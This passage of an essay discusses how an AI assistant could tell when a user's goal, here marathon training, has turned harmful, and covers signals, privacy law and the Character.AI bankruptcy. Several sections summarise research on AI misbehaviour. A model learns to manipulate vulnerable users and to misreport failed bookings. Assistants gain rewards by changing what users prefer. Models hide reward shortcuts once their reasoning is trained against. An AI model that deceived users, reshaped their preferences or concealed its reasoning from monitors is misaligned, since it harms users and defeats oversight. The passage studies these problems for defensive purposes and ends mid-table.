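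People sometimes ask for help to do less of something they keep choosing to do. In the two-selves model, this request is informative because a limit helps only someone who does more than their reflective self wants. A limit that ended each visit when the reflective self had had enough would save the person pW/(1 − p), which in the example is 3 at p = 0.75 and 0 at p = 0.

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this in their 2022 experiment *Digital Addiction*. They let some participants set limits on their future screen time, which substantially reduced their use. If they had already been using their phones as much as they wanted, the option should have changed little. Paying people to cut down for a while also reduced their use even after the payments ended, which suggests that some of the earlier use was habit.

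A request for limits is stronger evidence than the gap between intended and actual use, because the person acts on the intention before they are tempted. But, like regret, such a request depends on the person seeing the problem.

Many people also set limits without having lost control. *The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling* reports that 98 percent of the 50 most advertised gambling operators let customers set limits. Auer and Griffiths cite a study in which customers who chose to set spending limits stayed more loyal to the operator. Limits could have kept their gambling enjoyable, or careful people could be more likely both to set limits and to stay. Frequent changes to limits may be a better sign of lost control, and some researchers treat them as a marker of problem gambling.

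Whether a person keeps to a limit they requested could be stronger evidence of harm than the request itself, as an invented example shows. Suppose running has become harmful for 20 percent of runners, and 40 percent of those runners ask for a weekly cap, as do 25 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 1.6, so a request raises the probability of harm from 20 to 29 percent. Suppose also that 24 percent of the harmed runners ask for a cap and override it at least twice in a month, but only 4 percent of the others do. The ratio for this pattern is 6, so it raises the probability from 20 to 60 percent. An assistant that recorded only the current cap would lose the evidence of an override each time the runner raised the cap.

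### Staying because others stay

People may also keep doing something because everyone around them does it. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, describes a study of US college students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for a month and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Almost two thirds of active TikTok users appeared to be worse off because the platform existed.

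A student who is the only one to leave a platform misses the jokes and plans that friends share there, but would miss much less if those friends left too. Sunstein calls this a product trap. The student's continued use may be a sensible response to what everyone else is doing, so it doesn't show that the student likes the platform or uses it compulsively.

A student who keeps using TikTok but would be happier if it disappeared may not be showing a desire reversal, because other people's behaviour stays the same in the counterfactual where the student quits. If quitting while others stay would make the student worse off, continuing is still the better choice for them. An assistant that saw their complaints about TikTok and blocked the app could leave them lonelier.

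Sunstein also discusses an earlier Facebook experiment by Allcott and colleagues whose results are harder to explain. People who gave up the platform for four weeks were happier, less anxious and less depressed, yet they typically still wanted about $86 to stay away for another month, compared with $100 before the experiment. They may not have connected the small improvement with leaving Facebook, or they may have anchored on their first figure. They may also have valued things that the mood questions missed, such as keeping up with politics, which they knew less about after the break. So neither a person's demand for payment to stop nor their better mood during a break is enough to show whether continuing is good for them.

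The runner may be running this much only because her club's marathon group does. Suppose everyone in the group runs 115 km a week, but most would prefer 90. If she cuts back alone, she loses the company on the long runs, so she keeps going, and her log looks just like that of a runner who can't stop. The assistant could ask whether she would still run 115 km if the others ran less. If she says no, the assistant might suggest that she talk to the group about cutting back before it makes any change to her plan.

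## How each signal can be manipulated

The runner's answer about whether she would still run 115 km a week without her group is useful only if it is honest and reflects her own view. The AI assistant, whose success the answer helps to judge, could distort it, since training may have rewarded the assistant for keeping users satisfied. The runner could distort it herself because she may want to protect her plan. So could outside parties such as her employer, her club or the company that operates the assistant, which may want to keep her subscription. The table gives an invented example of how each party could distort each signal.

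| Signal | The AI system | The runner | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Keeps telling her that the extra training was a wise choice | Hides her doubts because everyone at work knows about the race | The company asks her the day after a personal best |
| Experience sampling | Sends praise shortly before each prompt | Taps "fine" to get rid of the question | The company words the question so that "fine" is the natural answer |
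| Longitudinal outcomes | Suggests activities that count as social in its records | Leaves out sick days | The company ends its follow-up before injuries appear |
| Physiological markers | Recommends slow breathing before the morning reading | Takes off her watch on bad nights | The manufacturer changes its stress formula |
| Behavioural traces | Talks her out of pausing her plan | Runs without her watch | The company hides the pause button |

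Some of these distortions change the record without changing the runner's life. Others change the runner herself, so that she sincerely gives a different answer, and these are harder to catch because nobody is lying.

### The price of faking

The runner can easily lie on a questionnaire, but faking behaviour can require sacrifices. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) analyses a policy that offers people incentives to choose sustainable options. Someone who already likes those options could imitate a more reluctant person to get better incentives, but they would then have to choose as that person would and give up options they prefer. Similarly, a runner who wants her log to show a moderate 90 km a week must either run only 90 km or run the extra distance without her watch, in which case her assistant plans from false data.

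The effect of concealment depends on who conceals. In the earlier example of an easy training week, 50 percent of the harmed runners and 15 percent of the others reported low mood, and a report of low mood raised the probability of harm from 20 to 45 percent. If half of those with low mood in each group hide it from an employer who can see the answers, a report still raises the probability to 45 percent, but the absence of a report lowers it only to 17 percent instead of 13. If the harmed runners have more to hide, so that 60 percent of those with low mood conceal it compared with 20 percent in the other group, a report raises the probability only to 29 percent.

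A company can influence its users through the assistant's words. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sorts manipulative chatbot outputs by whether they shape what people believe, how long they keep using the system, or what they decide. In the runner's case, a false belief about overtraining could reduce her regret, longer chats would change her behavioural record, and a nudge to enter another race would make her look committed.

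### When the system can change the judge

If an assistant is rewarded whenever the runner approves of her plan, it can get more reward by improving the plan or by changing her until she approves of a worse one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. The usual model of an AI agent has one reward function, R, which scores every action. The paper replaces it with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same person may score the same action differently at different times, and the designer has to choose which scores count.

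In their simplest case, an AI system can show a man called Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing at each step. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories and would score each showing at −100, but the first one turns him into a believer who scores each showing at +100. The table adds up the scores if the system shows him one at every step, assuming doing nothing is worth 0.

| Showings | Judged by Bob as he was at first | Judged by Bob at each moment | Judged by Bob at the end |
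|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| 10 | −1,000 | +800 | +1,000 |

Changing Bob gives a higher score from the third showing onwards if his moment-by-moment scores count, and immediately if only the final Bob's scores count. The original Bob would not have wanted to be changed in either case.

The three ways of scoring correspond roughly to a stated desire, experience sampling and later regret. An assistant rewarded for the runner's ratings during the summer would have some reason to change what she enjoys. One rewarded for low regret in October would have more reason, because her earlier objections would not affect its reward. If it taught her not to mind a damaged hip, she would be content in the way the fox was after deciding the grapes were sour, but the assistant would have been rewarded for changing her mind.

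Letting a person's original desires decide is not safe either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but once he does, he dislikes his life and scores it at −10 per step. If the assistant's reward is still based on his original ambition, it will keep encouraging him despite this desire reversal.

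Making a system plan less far ahead can remove one incentive to change people but create others. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a person has two possible states and cannot return to the first after leaving it. They prove that a system that maximises moment-by-moment scores over a long enough period will always move the person to the second state if the average long-run score there would be higher than the best available in the first. A system that ignores the future will instead choose clickbait every time, because clickbait raises a user's engagement today and damages their trust later.

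Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows influence people might not want or makes the system too cautious. The most cautious objective accepts a course of action only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would rate it at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition. A running assistant that followed this rule might be unable to recommend any marathon plan, because some possible version of the runner would hate it.

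The scores alone cannot show whether the influence is bad. If Bob is afraid of water and the showings are swimming lessons, the scores are the same, but most people would call the influence help. These small, invented cases assume the designer already knows how people's judgements will change. They prove that the incentives can exist, but they don't show how often real systems act on them.

A system can also change a user's judgment without any incentive to do so. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preferences were weak. Past investment also makes people more likely to persist with a failing plan. If the assistant reminds the runner in February to book her race and hotel early, she may express fewer doubts in June.

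A company could profit from such effects over longer periods. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for systems that gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. Even an honest survey would then find that users were getting what they wanted.

### What training on ratings does

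Experiments with language models suggest that these incentives can affect behaviour quickly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the test situations. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft among users who would reward it for doing so. It also learned to respond to flight bookings that failed out of the user's sight by claiming they had succeeded or suggesting that the trip was a bad idea.

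In one version of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. An auditor who read 50 random conversations from such a service would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with these vulnerable users. An average satisfaction score would be even less likely to reveal the problem.

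Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often showed little difference between the manipulative models and the original.

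The study's main weakness is that language models played the users. The researchers also had a model write descriptions of the vulnerable users that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which probably made these users easier to spot than real ones.

Ratings from real people push models in a similar but milder direction. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on preferences that people had given two years earlier. They then invited 530 of those people, from 52 countries, to try the models without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the newly trained models to the original, but those models were also wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The experiment took less than an hour on average, so it could not show whether these traits did harm. But a developer who relied on the ratings would have strengthened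 these traits, just as approval ratings would have favoured some of the disempowering conversations with Claude.

### Feedback after the outcome

One remedy is to ask people for feedback only after they have seen what happened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation with an AI adviser. Let U be the benefit that the person's later decisions bring them. Then

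foresight value = the average U expected under the person's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = the average U expected under a separate model of the world.

The adviser can raise the foresight value by making the person too optimistic, but this doesn't raise the hindsight value if the model of the world does not take the adviser's claims as input. That model can be useful even if it is inaccurate, because the adviser gains nothing by distorting its predictions.

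Liang and colleagues see the failure of foresight as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. They tested their remedy on a shopping assistant. A simulated customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and had to rely on the assistant to learn which products had it. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

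With one training method, a model that learned from immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' actual benefit was −0.71. When evaluators saw a simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction was 0.41 and the benefit was 0.18. When the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, the benefit was 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people. Each participant got a shopping task and an assistant trained in one of the two ways. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

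| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating at once, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. Among people who used the assistant trained on hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to benefit more. The study found no significant link for the assistant trained on immediate ratings. That training had apparently made the ratings much less informative about benefit, as Goodhart's law would predict.

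The setting strongly favoured hindsight. The purchases were artificial, the requirement was clear, and buyers learned the truth within minutes. Returning a television also doesn't involve the attachments that can make people glad of a bad choice. But people who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not find out whether they had missed a good product. Similarly, the runner will never see the summer she would have had at 90 km.

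Hindsight also has to cover a long enough period. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback after N steps approaches the ideal as N grows, and that the omitted benefits shrink in proportion to γ^(N+1), where γ is the weight a person gives each step relative to the one before. If the runner gives each week 99 percent of the weight of the previous week, feedback after eight weeks could still leave out as much as 0.99⁹, or 91 percent, of the largest possible difference between two plans, and it could easily miss a worn hip.

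Simulated hindsight has a more basic limit, which is that Liang and colleagues treat the person's preferences as fixed and assume only their predictions can be influenced. Hindsight would change nothing in Bob's case, because he has seen the outcome, has no false expectation about which videos he will get, and gives them the highest score. Simulated hindsight therefore defends well against an assistant that oversells a marathon plan, but poorly against one that changes what the runner cares about.

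### Does a signal stay honest if nobody trains on it?

If training on a signal corrupts it, a designer might keep some signals out of training and only monitor them. For instance, the assistant could learn from the runner's ratings of its advice, while her regret and sleep served only as checks. The assistant would have no incentive to distort those readings, since changing them would not affect its reward.

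An assistant that lost reward whenever the runner expressed regret might learn to steer the conversation away from the subject. A small training run at Google, which was not part of any released model, offers an analogy. Google used the run to estimate what happens when training pressure is applied directly to a model's written reasoning, according to its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Terms associated with shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn reward without doing the task properly, became 61 percent less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

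The shopping study also supports monitoring a signal without training on it. The first assistant was not trained on later ratings or returns, and both revealed the harm that its immediate ratings concealed. But the sycophancy tests in Williams and colleagues' study were not used in training either, and they often missed the manipulation. The later ratings worked because they depended on whether the product was suitable, which the assistant could not change by talking. A monitored signal must also depend on something the assistant cannot control.

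Training an assistant on one signal can distort another. If the assistant learns that praise improves the ratings of its advice, the same praise may make a runner less likely to regret her training. Her lack of regret would then be misleading, even though nobody rewarded the assistant for reducing her regret.

Operators can also optimize for a monitored signal when they choose which model to release. Suppose a company tests ten versions of an assistant and releases the one whose users report the least regret. If the versions vary as much in how well they hide regret as in how much they help, and the two are unrelated, then on average only half of the chosen version's advantage in reported regret over a typical version comes from real help. If they vary three times as much in hiding regret, only a tenth does. One such choice distorts the signal less than thousands of training steps would,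 but a company that repeats it with every release, building on the version it chose last time, gradually trains the assistant to lower reported regret.

The company may also decide to use the signal in training after all. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) shows how to do this with the ordinary messages people send after an answer. The model reconsiders its original answer in light of the user's next message and is trained to use the words that now seem more likely more often. Training on 14,000 real conversations made several models better at following instructions. This is useful when someone complains about an answer's format. But if the runner writes "I wish I'd rested", a method like this would turn that evidence of regret into a training signal too.

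A model might also infer which signals its developers monitor. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google's model is much more aware of being evaluated than its predecessors. He also quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its monitors, but suggests that indirect pressure may still be making models' reasoning harder to monitor. Knowledge of a check becomes dangerous if training has also taught the model to care about passing checks, or about the approval and continued use that depend on them, because it would then have a reason to cheat.

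Keeping a signal out of training slows its corruption but does not guarantee that it stays accurate. The protection is stronger if an outside body collects the signal and the company rarely sees it, because the company then has fewer chances to select versions of the assistant that score well on it. However, the company also takes longer to find out when its assistant is doing harm.

### Which signals are easiest to distort

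A reasonable order for the signals, from easiest to hardest to manipulate, is regret, experience sampling, behavioural traces, physiological markers and longitudinal outcomes. This order is a judgement, since the experiments above mainly tested ratings and one simple form of regret.

Regret comes first because it depends on an alternative the runner has to imagine, and an assistant that talks to her every day can reduce her regret by helping her imagine a worse one. She can also hide her regret with a single false answer, and a company can ask her when she is likely to report little of it. Regret is much harder to distort when the outcome is plain, as when the shoppers learned that their television lacked the right screen.

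Experience sampling is slightly harder to manipulate. The runner knows directly whether she dreads a run, and if the prompts come at random, an assistant would have to lift her mood all day to distort the average. But praise can still lift her mood for a few minutes, and she can enter a false answer with one tap.

Behavioural traces are harder for the runner to fake, because she has to change what she does or stop recording it. The company can distort them much more easily, since it can change how often people pause their plans by moving a button. If the same company designs the app and interprets the log, behavioural traces should rank as the signal most open to manipulation.

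Physiological markers are fairly resistant to an assistant's words, because encouragement can't turn five hours of sleep into eight. The runner can take off her watch, but the assistant can notice the gap in the data. A manufacturer can change a stress score with a software update, which is a good reason to keep the underlying heartbeat intervals too.

Longitudinal outcomes are the hardest signal to distort if the records come from several places. Her employer counts her sick days, her doctor has the scan of her hip, and her sister knows how often they meet. A false picture would require several of these sources to be wrong in the same direction. Outcomes can still mislead through the choice of what to count and when to stop. A company that ends its follow-up after eight weeks can report every figure accurately and still miss the problem with her hip.

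## What each signal costs in privacy

The runner's employer, doctor and sister can help keep the record of her year accurate, but the assistant would need to see her sick days, the scan of her hip and how many Sundays she came to breakfast. Each source that makes the record harder to distort also gives the assistant's company more data that it could lose, sell or misuse.

To compare how the signals affect privacy, it helps to ask what the assistant collects, what else someone could infer from it, who else it exposes, and how long the assistant must keep it for the signal to work.

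| Signal | What the assistant collects | What else it may reveal | Who else it exposes | How long it must keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | An occasional rating, perhaps with a reason | Little from the rating, much more from the reason | Anyone she names | Months, to keep an early baseline |
| Experience sampling | About 40 answers a week | Depression, her daily routine | The people she is with, if the questions ask | Months |
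| Longitudinal outcomes | Sick days, work reviews, savings, evenings out | Pregnancy, debt, a failing relationship | Her sister, friends and colleagues | Years |
| Physiological markers | Pulse, sleep and movement, day and night | Drinking, illness | Whoever shares her bed | About ten weeks to detect an hour's lost sleep |
| Behavioural traces | Runs, routes, pauses, purchases | Her address, her beliefs, her habits | Her running partners | From before the turn |

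Regret ratings reveal the least. A monthly rating comes to twelve numbers a year, and the user knows exactly what she has disclosed because she typed it. She has to disclose more, though, for the comparisons that make the rating useful. If the assistant also asks how much she regrets her job, it will have a record of what she thinks of her employer, which she may never have told anyone. Experience sampling collects similar answers far more often, and even the prompts she misses show when she sleeps, works and runs.

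Long-term outcome records reveal a great deal about a user because they cover so much of her life. Continuous sensing also reveals things she never chose to report. Results from Whoop bands suggest that an assistant that measures her pulse to detect strain may learn more about her drinking than about her strain.

Behavioural traces often require no new data collection, since the company already has her training log, just as a gambling operator already has a record of every bet. But using existing records for a new purpose can also wrong her.

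### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues in *Privacy in Context* (2010) that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, such as a clinic or a friendship, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. She calls this idea contextual integrity. Describing a flow means specifying who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or with consent. Changing any one of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

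Suppose the runner tells the assistant in August that she has been crying before work, and the company passes this on to her employer. The information is still true and only the recipient has changed. On Nissenbaum's account, the company wrongs her even if the employer never acts on what it learns, because she spoke on the terms on which people talk to a coach. Treating privacy as only secrecy would miss this wrong, since she had already told the assistant. Treating it as only control might miss it too, since a box she ticked in January could count as permission.

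Nissenbaum's theory relies heavily on existing norms, some of which are bad. Norms of family privacy, for example, have long helped to hide domestic violence. She therefore allows a new flow of information to override an old norm if it better serves the setting's values and purposes. The theory is harder to apply where norms have not settled, and people have not agreed whether an AI assistant is more like a coach, a doctor or a diary.

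Looking for a desire reversal is awkward because the runner shared her pulse to get a training plan, and the assistant would use it to judge whether she should still be pursuing the goal. Most runners would expect a human coach to mention a limp, but not to read their messages to a sister. By that standard, looking for signs of harm in the training log is much easier to defend than searching her calendar without asking.

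### Unnamed records

Removing names before sharing data, as companies often promise to do, may not keep people from being singled out. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone location records from 1.5 million people. The records placed each person only to the nearest hour and antenna, yet four such points were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution, so making the records ten times coarser would reduce it by only about a fifth.

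Putting a name to a record that has been singled out takes a second source, such as the names and finishing times that race organisers publish. An unnamed file from the runner's watch would show a 42.2 km run on the day of last year's marathon, with her time to the second. Together with her sex and age, that would often be enough to find her in the results. Whoever found her would also have her sleep and pulse data and know the street where her runs begin.

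Movement data can identify people even without locations. In 2018, Liangyuan Na and colleagues combined activity totals for 20-minute periods from a US health survey with basic demographic facts. Their algorithm matched about 95 percent of some 4,700 adults to the right records. Matching would be harder among millions of people, and the demographic facts probably helped the algorithm.

People reveal facts in chats that they never meant to mention. For *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues had language models read the comments of 520 Reddit users and guess attributes such as their location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. In one example, a commuter's complaint about waiting for a "hook turn" suggests that they live in Melbourne, because drivers associate the manoeuvre with that city. Current models are far more capable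 than the ones tested.

People also reveal a lot about themselves directly. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the 1.5 million Claude conversations they studied, or roughly 5,000. An assistant that stores its conversations to look for regret will also store conversations like these.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July but left the emotion ban unchanged. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists as examples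 a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition, and a system that monitors students' attention.

Under the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025, the exceptions do not cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems meant to detect burnout or depression there. So the runner's employer could not give her a watch whose AI infers from her pulse that she dreads her mornings, even if the employer wanted to help.

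The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, because that is how the Act defines emotion recognition. *Recital 18*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, counts sadness and satisfaction as emotions but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. A system that used her heartbeat to tell her employer she was miserable would therefore be banned, but one that used the same data to report that she was exhausted might not be. The Commission's guidelines also treat the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric, but not the content of what they write. An employer's chatbot that inferred misery from her messages might therefore escape the ban, though data protection law would still apply.

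The ban does not cover an assistant that the runner uses at home. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* lists the conditions that must all be met, including that the system operates in a workplace or in education. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition elsewhere have had to notify the people exposed to it, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition, will apply only from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned.

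The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers all five signals. Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These categories include data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, and data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that they also include data that disclose such facts indirectly, as a partner's name can disclose someone's sexual orientation. Even a training log probably becomes health data once an assistant uses it to infer depression. The GDPR also requires companies to collect data for specified purposes and keep them no longer than necessary for those purposes.

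Developers of high-risk AI systems could already use special categories of data to find and correct bias when this was strictly necessary. July's amendment also extended this permission, now in Article 4a of the AI Act, to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems. They may not pass the data on, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A company could use this permission to check whether its detector misses more reversals in one ethnic group than in another, but not to look for the reversals themselves.

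In the United States, the medical privacy law HIPAA binds doctors and insurers but not most apps, and several states have tried to fill the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) protects vital signs and health information that a company infers from other data. Companies need consent to collect more of this data than their service requires and a signed authorisation to sell any of it, and residents can sue. California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut also have chatbot safety laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG on AI selling user conversations* (2026).

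State laws on neural data would probably protect the runner less. California protects measurements of the central and peripheral nervous systems but excludes information inferred from non-neural data. Heart rate variability reflects the nervous system, but her watch calculates it from blood flow, so it probably isn't covered. Connecticut covers only the central nervous system. Colorado's rule applies when a company uses the data to identify someone, but the assistant would use it to look for strain in a user it has already identified.

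### What happened to Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, whose users took part in the year-long survey of companion chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. After filing, it put its platform and its users' conversations up for auction.

A coalition of 42 attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). In some of these chats, people had discussed self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists or physicians. The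 company had linked each chat to a profile and an IP address. It had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the attorneys general argued that the proposed terms would not bind the buyer to that policy or to users' requests for deletion.

The contract sounds more reassuring. In it, Character.AI declares that users' consents allow the buyer to keep processing the data for the same purposes as before, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026). The contract also excludes data that the company was legally required to delete before the sale. Both accounts may be accurate, because a seller can assure a buyer that a transfer is lawful without promising users anything about what the buyer will do. The court also ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to review the sale and recommend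 safeguards, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*.

The winning bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed on 13 November 2026. It offered $24.7 million in cash and about $32 million in total value. Character.AI denied selling user data to a data buyer in the announcement quoted in Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. It said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 would transfer. The sale still needs a judge's approval, and Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) dates the hearing to 7 and 8 December.

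The best argument for the transfer is continuity. If the new owner runs the same service under the same rules, the setting in which people confided has hardly changed, and many users would rather keep their characters than lose them. But the recipient is now a company that did not yet exist when people wrote to a "therapist" character in 2024, so they could not have considered whether to trust it.

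The records offered in the sale included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. If a runner's AI assistant estimated a 60 percent chance that her training had become harmful, it would create the same kind of record. That estimate could be worth more to an insurer or a company selling painkillers than the heart-rate data behind it. It would also be easier to pass on, because it is a single number that takes no expertise to read.

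Privacy law sometimes treats a bankruptcy differently from an ordinary sale. Washington's act requires no signed authorisation when health data pass to a buyer who takes over a bankrupt company's assets and complies with the act. Courts and bidders can add conditions. Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025) reports that when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt, its co-founder and a research institute agreed to pay $305 million for customers' DNA data and accepted new limits on its use. DNA also describes the customers' relatives, most of whom never agreed to share their data. Similarly, if the assistant counted the runner's breakfasts with her sister, it would hold information about the sister that she may not have agreed to share.

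### Safeguards

One safeguard is to analyse the data on the runner's own device. Her phone could store the heartbeat intervals, compare this month's sleep with last spring's and show her the result. The company would never receive the readings, so it could not sell them if it went bankrupt. This would also ease the conflict between privacy and the defence against manipulation, which involves keeping the raw intervals in case the manufacturer changes its stress formula.

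But a partner who knows the user's passcode can open the phone, and an automatic backup may copy everything to a server. The most capable AI models run in data centres, so a conversation with one of them usually leaves the device. And a company that never sees any results will find it harder to learn that its detector misses half of the reversals.

Deleting data early limits what anyone can steal or sell later. In the Australian betting study, 30 days of account data predicted problem gambling about as well as six months did, so an operator might be able to delete older data with little loss of accuracy. But an assistant that deleted everything after 30 days would have no record by July of how the runner was doing in May. It could keep a weekly average for each measure as her baseline and delete the readings behind it, including her routes.

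Deletion also depends on events outside the company's control. In May 2025, because the *New York Times* was suing OpenAI over copyright, a US court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves.

A company can also study its users in groups. Sharma and colleagues did this with Clio, a tool developed by Anthropic. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The tool then groups similar summaries, discards groups that come from too few people, and has a model describe the rest. An analyst might learn, without reading any user's messages, that many people ask for word-for-word scripts to send to a partner.

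Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single conversations, so they could see regret only when someone expressed it in the same chat as the advice. Clio limits what analysts see, but the original conversations remain stored, and a court order or a sale could still give others access to them.

### An answer nobody can hold against her

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects people at the moment they answer. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 1,000 runners believe that running is now doing them more harm than good. Each runner tosses a coin in private. On heads, she answers truthfully. On tails, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. If π is the true share of "yes", then

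share answering "yes" = ½π + ½ × ½ = ½π + ¼.

If 30 percent answer "yes", π is 10 percent. About 500 runners answered at random, which accounts for 250 of the 300 "yes" answers, and the other 50 came from the 500 who told the truth.

The company has learned the rate without learning who is affected. Runners whose true answer is "yes" say "yes" 75 percent of the time, and those whose true answer is "no" say "yes" 25 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is therefore 3, which raises the probability that a runner's true answer is "yes" only from 10 to 25 percent. She can always say that her answer came from the coin. The general version of this guarantee is called local differential privacy, and it limits the likelihood ratio of any answer a person could send.

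At these rates, the noise means the company would need about nine times as many runners to estimate the share as precisely as it could with honest direct answers. That may still be worthwhile if people would lie when asked directly.

The same noise is a more serious problem for an assistant trying to help one runner. In the earlier example, expressed regret had a likelihood ratio of 3.4 and raised the probability of harm from 20 to 46 percent. If she answered the question about regret using the coin-toss method, the ratio would fall to 1.4 and the probability would rise only to 26 percent. The method works by making each person's answer a poor guide to that person, so her answer would be no use for deciding whether to speak to her about easing off.

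Asking her every week with fresh coin tosses would gradually reveal her true answer. Each "yes" to the question about harm multiplies the odds that her true answer is "yes" by 3, and each "no" divides them by 3. If her true answer stays "yes" for 12 weeks, she will give about nine "yes" answers and three "no" answers, which multiplies the odds by 3⁶, or 729. The probability that her true answer is "yes" then rises from 10 to about 99 percent, and anyone who obtains the record can do the same calculation.

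A better arrangement would have her phone look for signs of harm in her own unaltered data and show the result only to her, while the company received a single randomised answer for its statistics. The company could then learn that a tenth of its runners were in trouble and change its training plans, without holding a list of those runners. Her phone would still contain the result, so she would need to be able to delete it.

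## Combining the signals and deciding what to do

The calculation has to turn several weak signals into one decision, whether it runs on the runner's phone or on a company's server. The table compares the five signals. Its ratings for noise, distortion and privacy are rough judgements.

| Signal | Forms of reversal it can reveal | Delay | Noise | Ease of distortion | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
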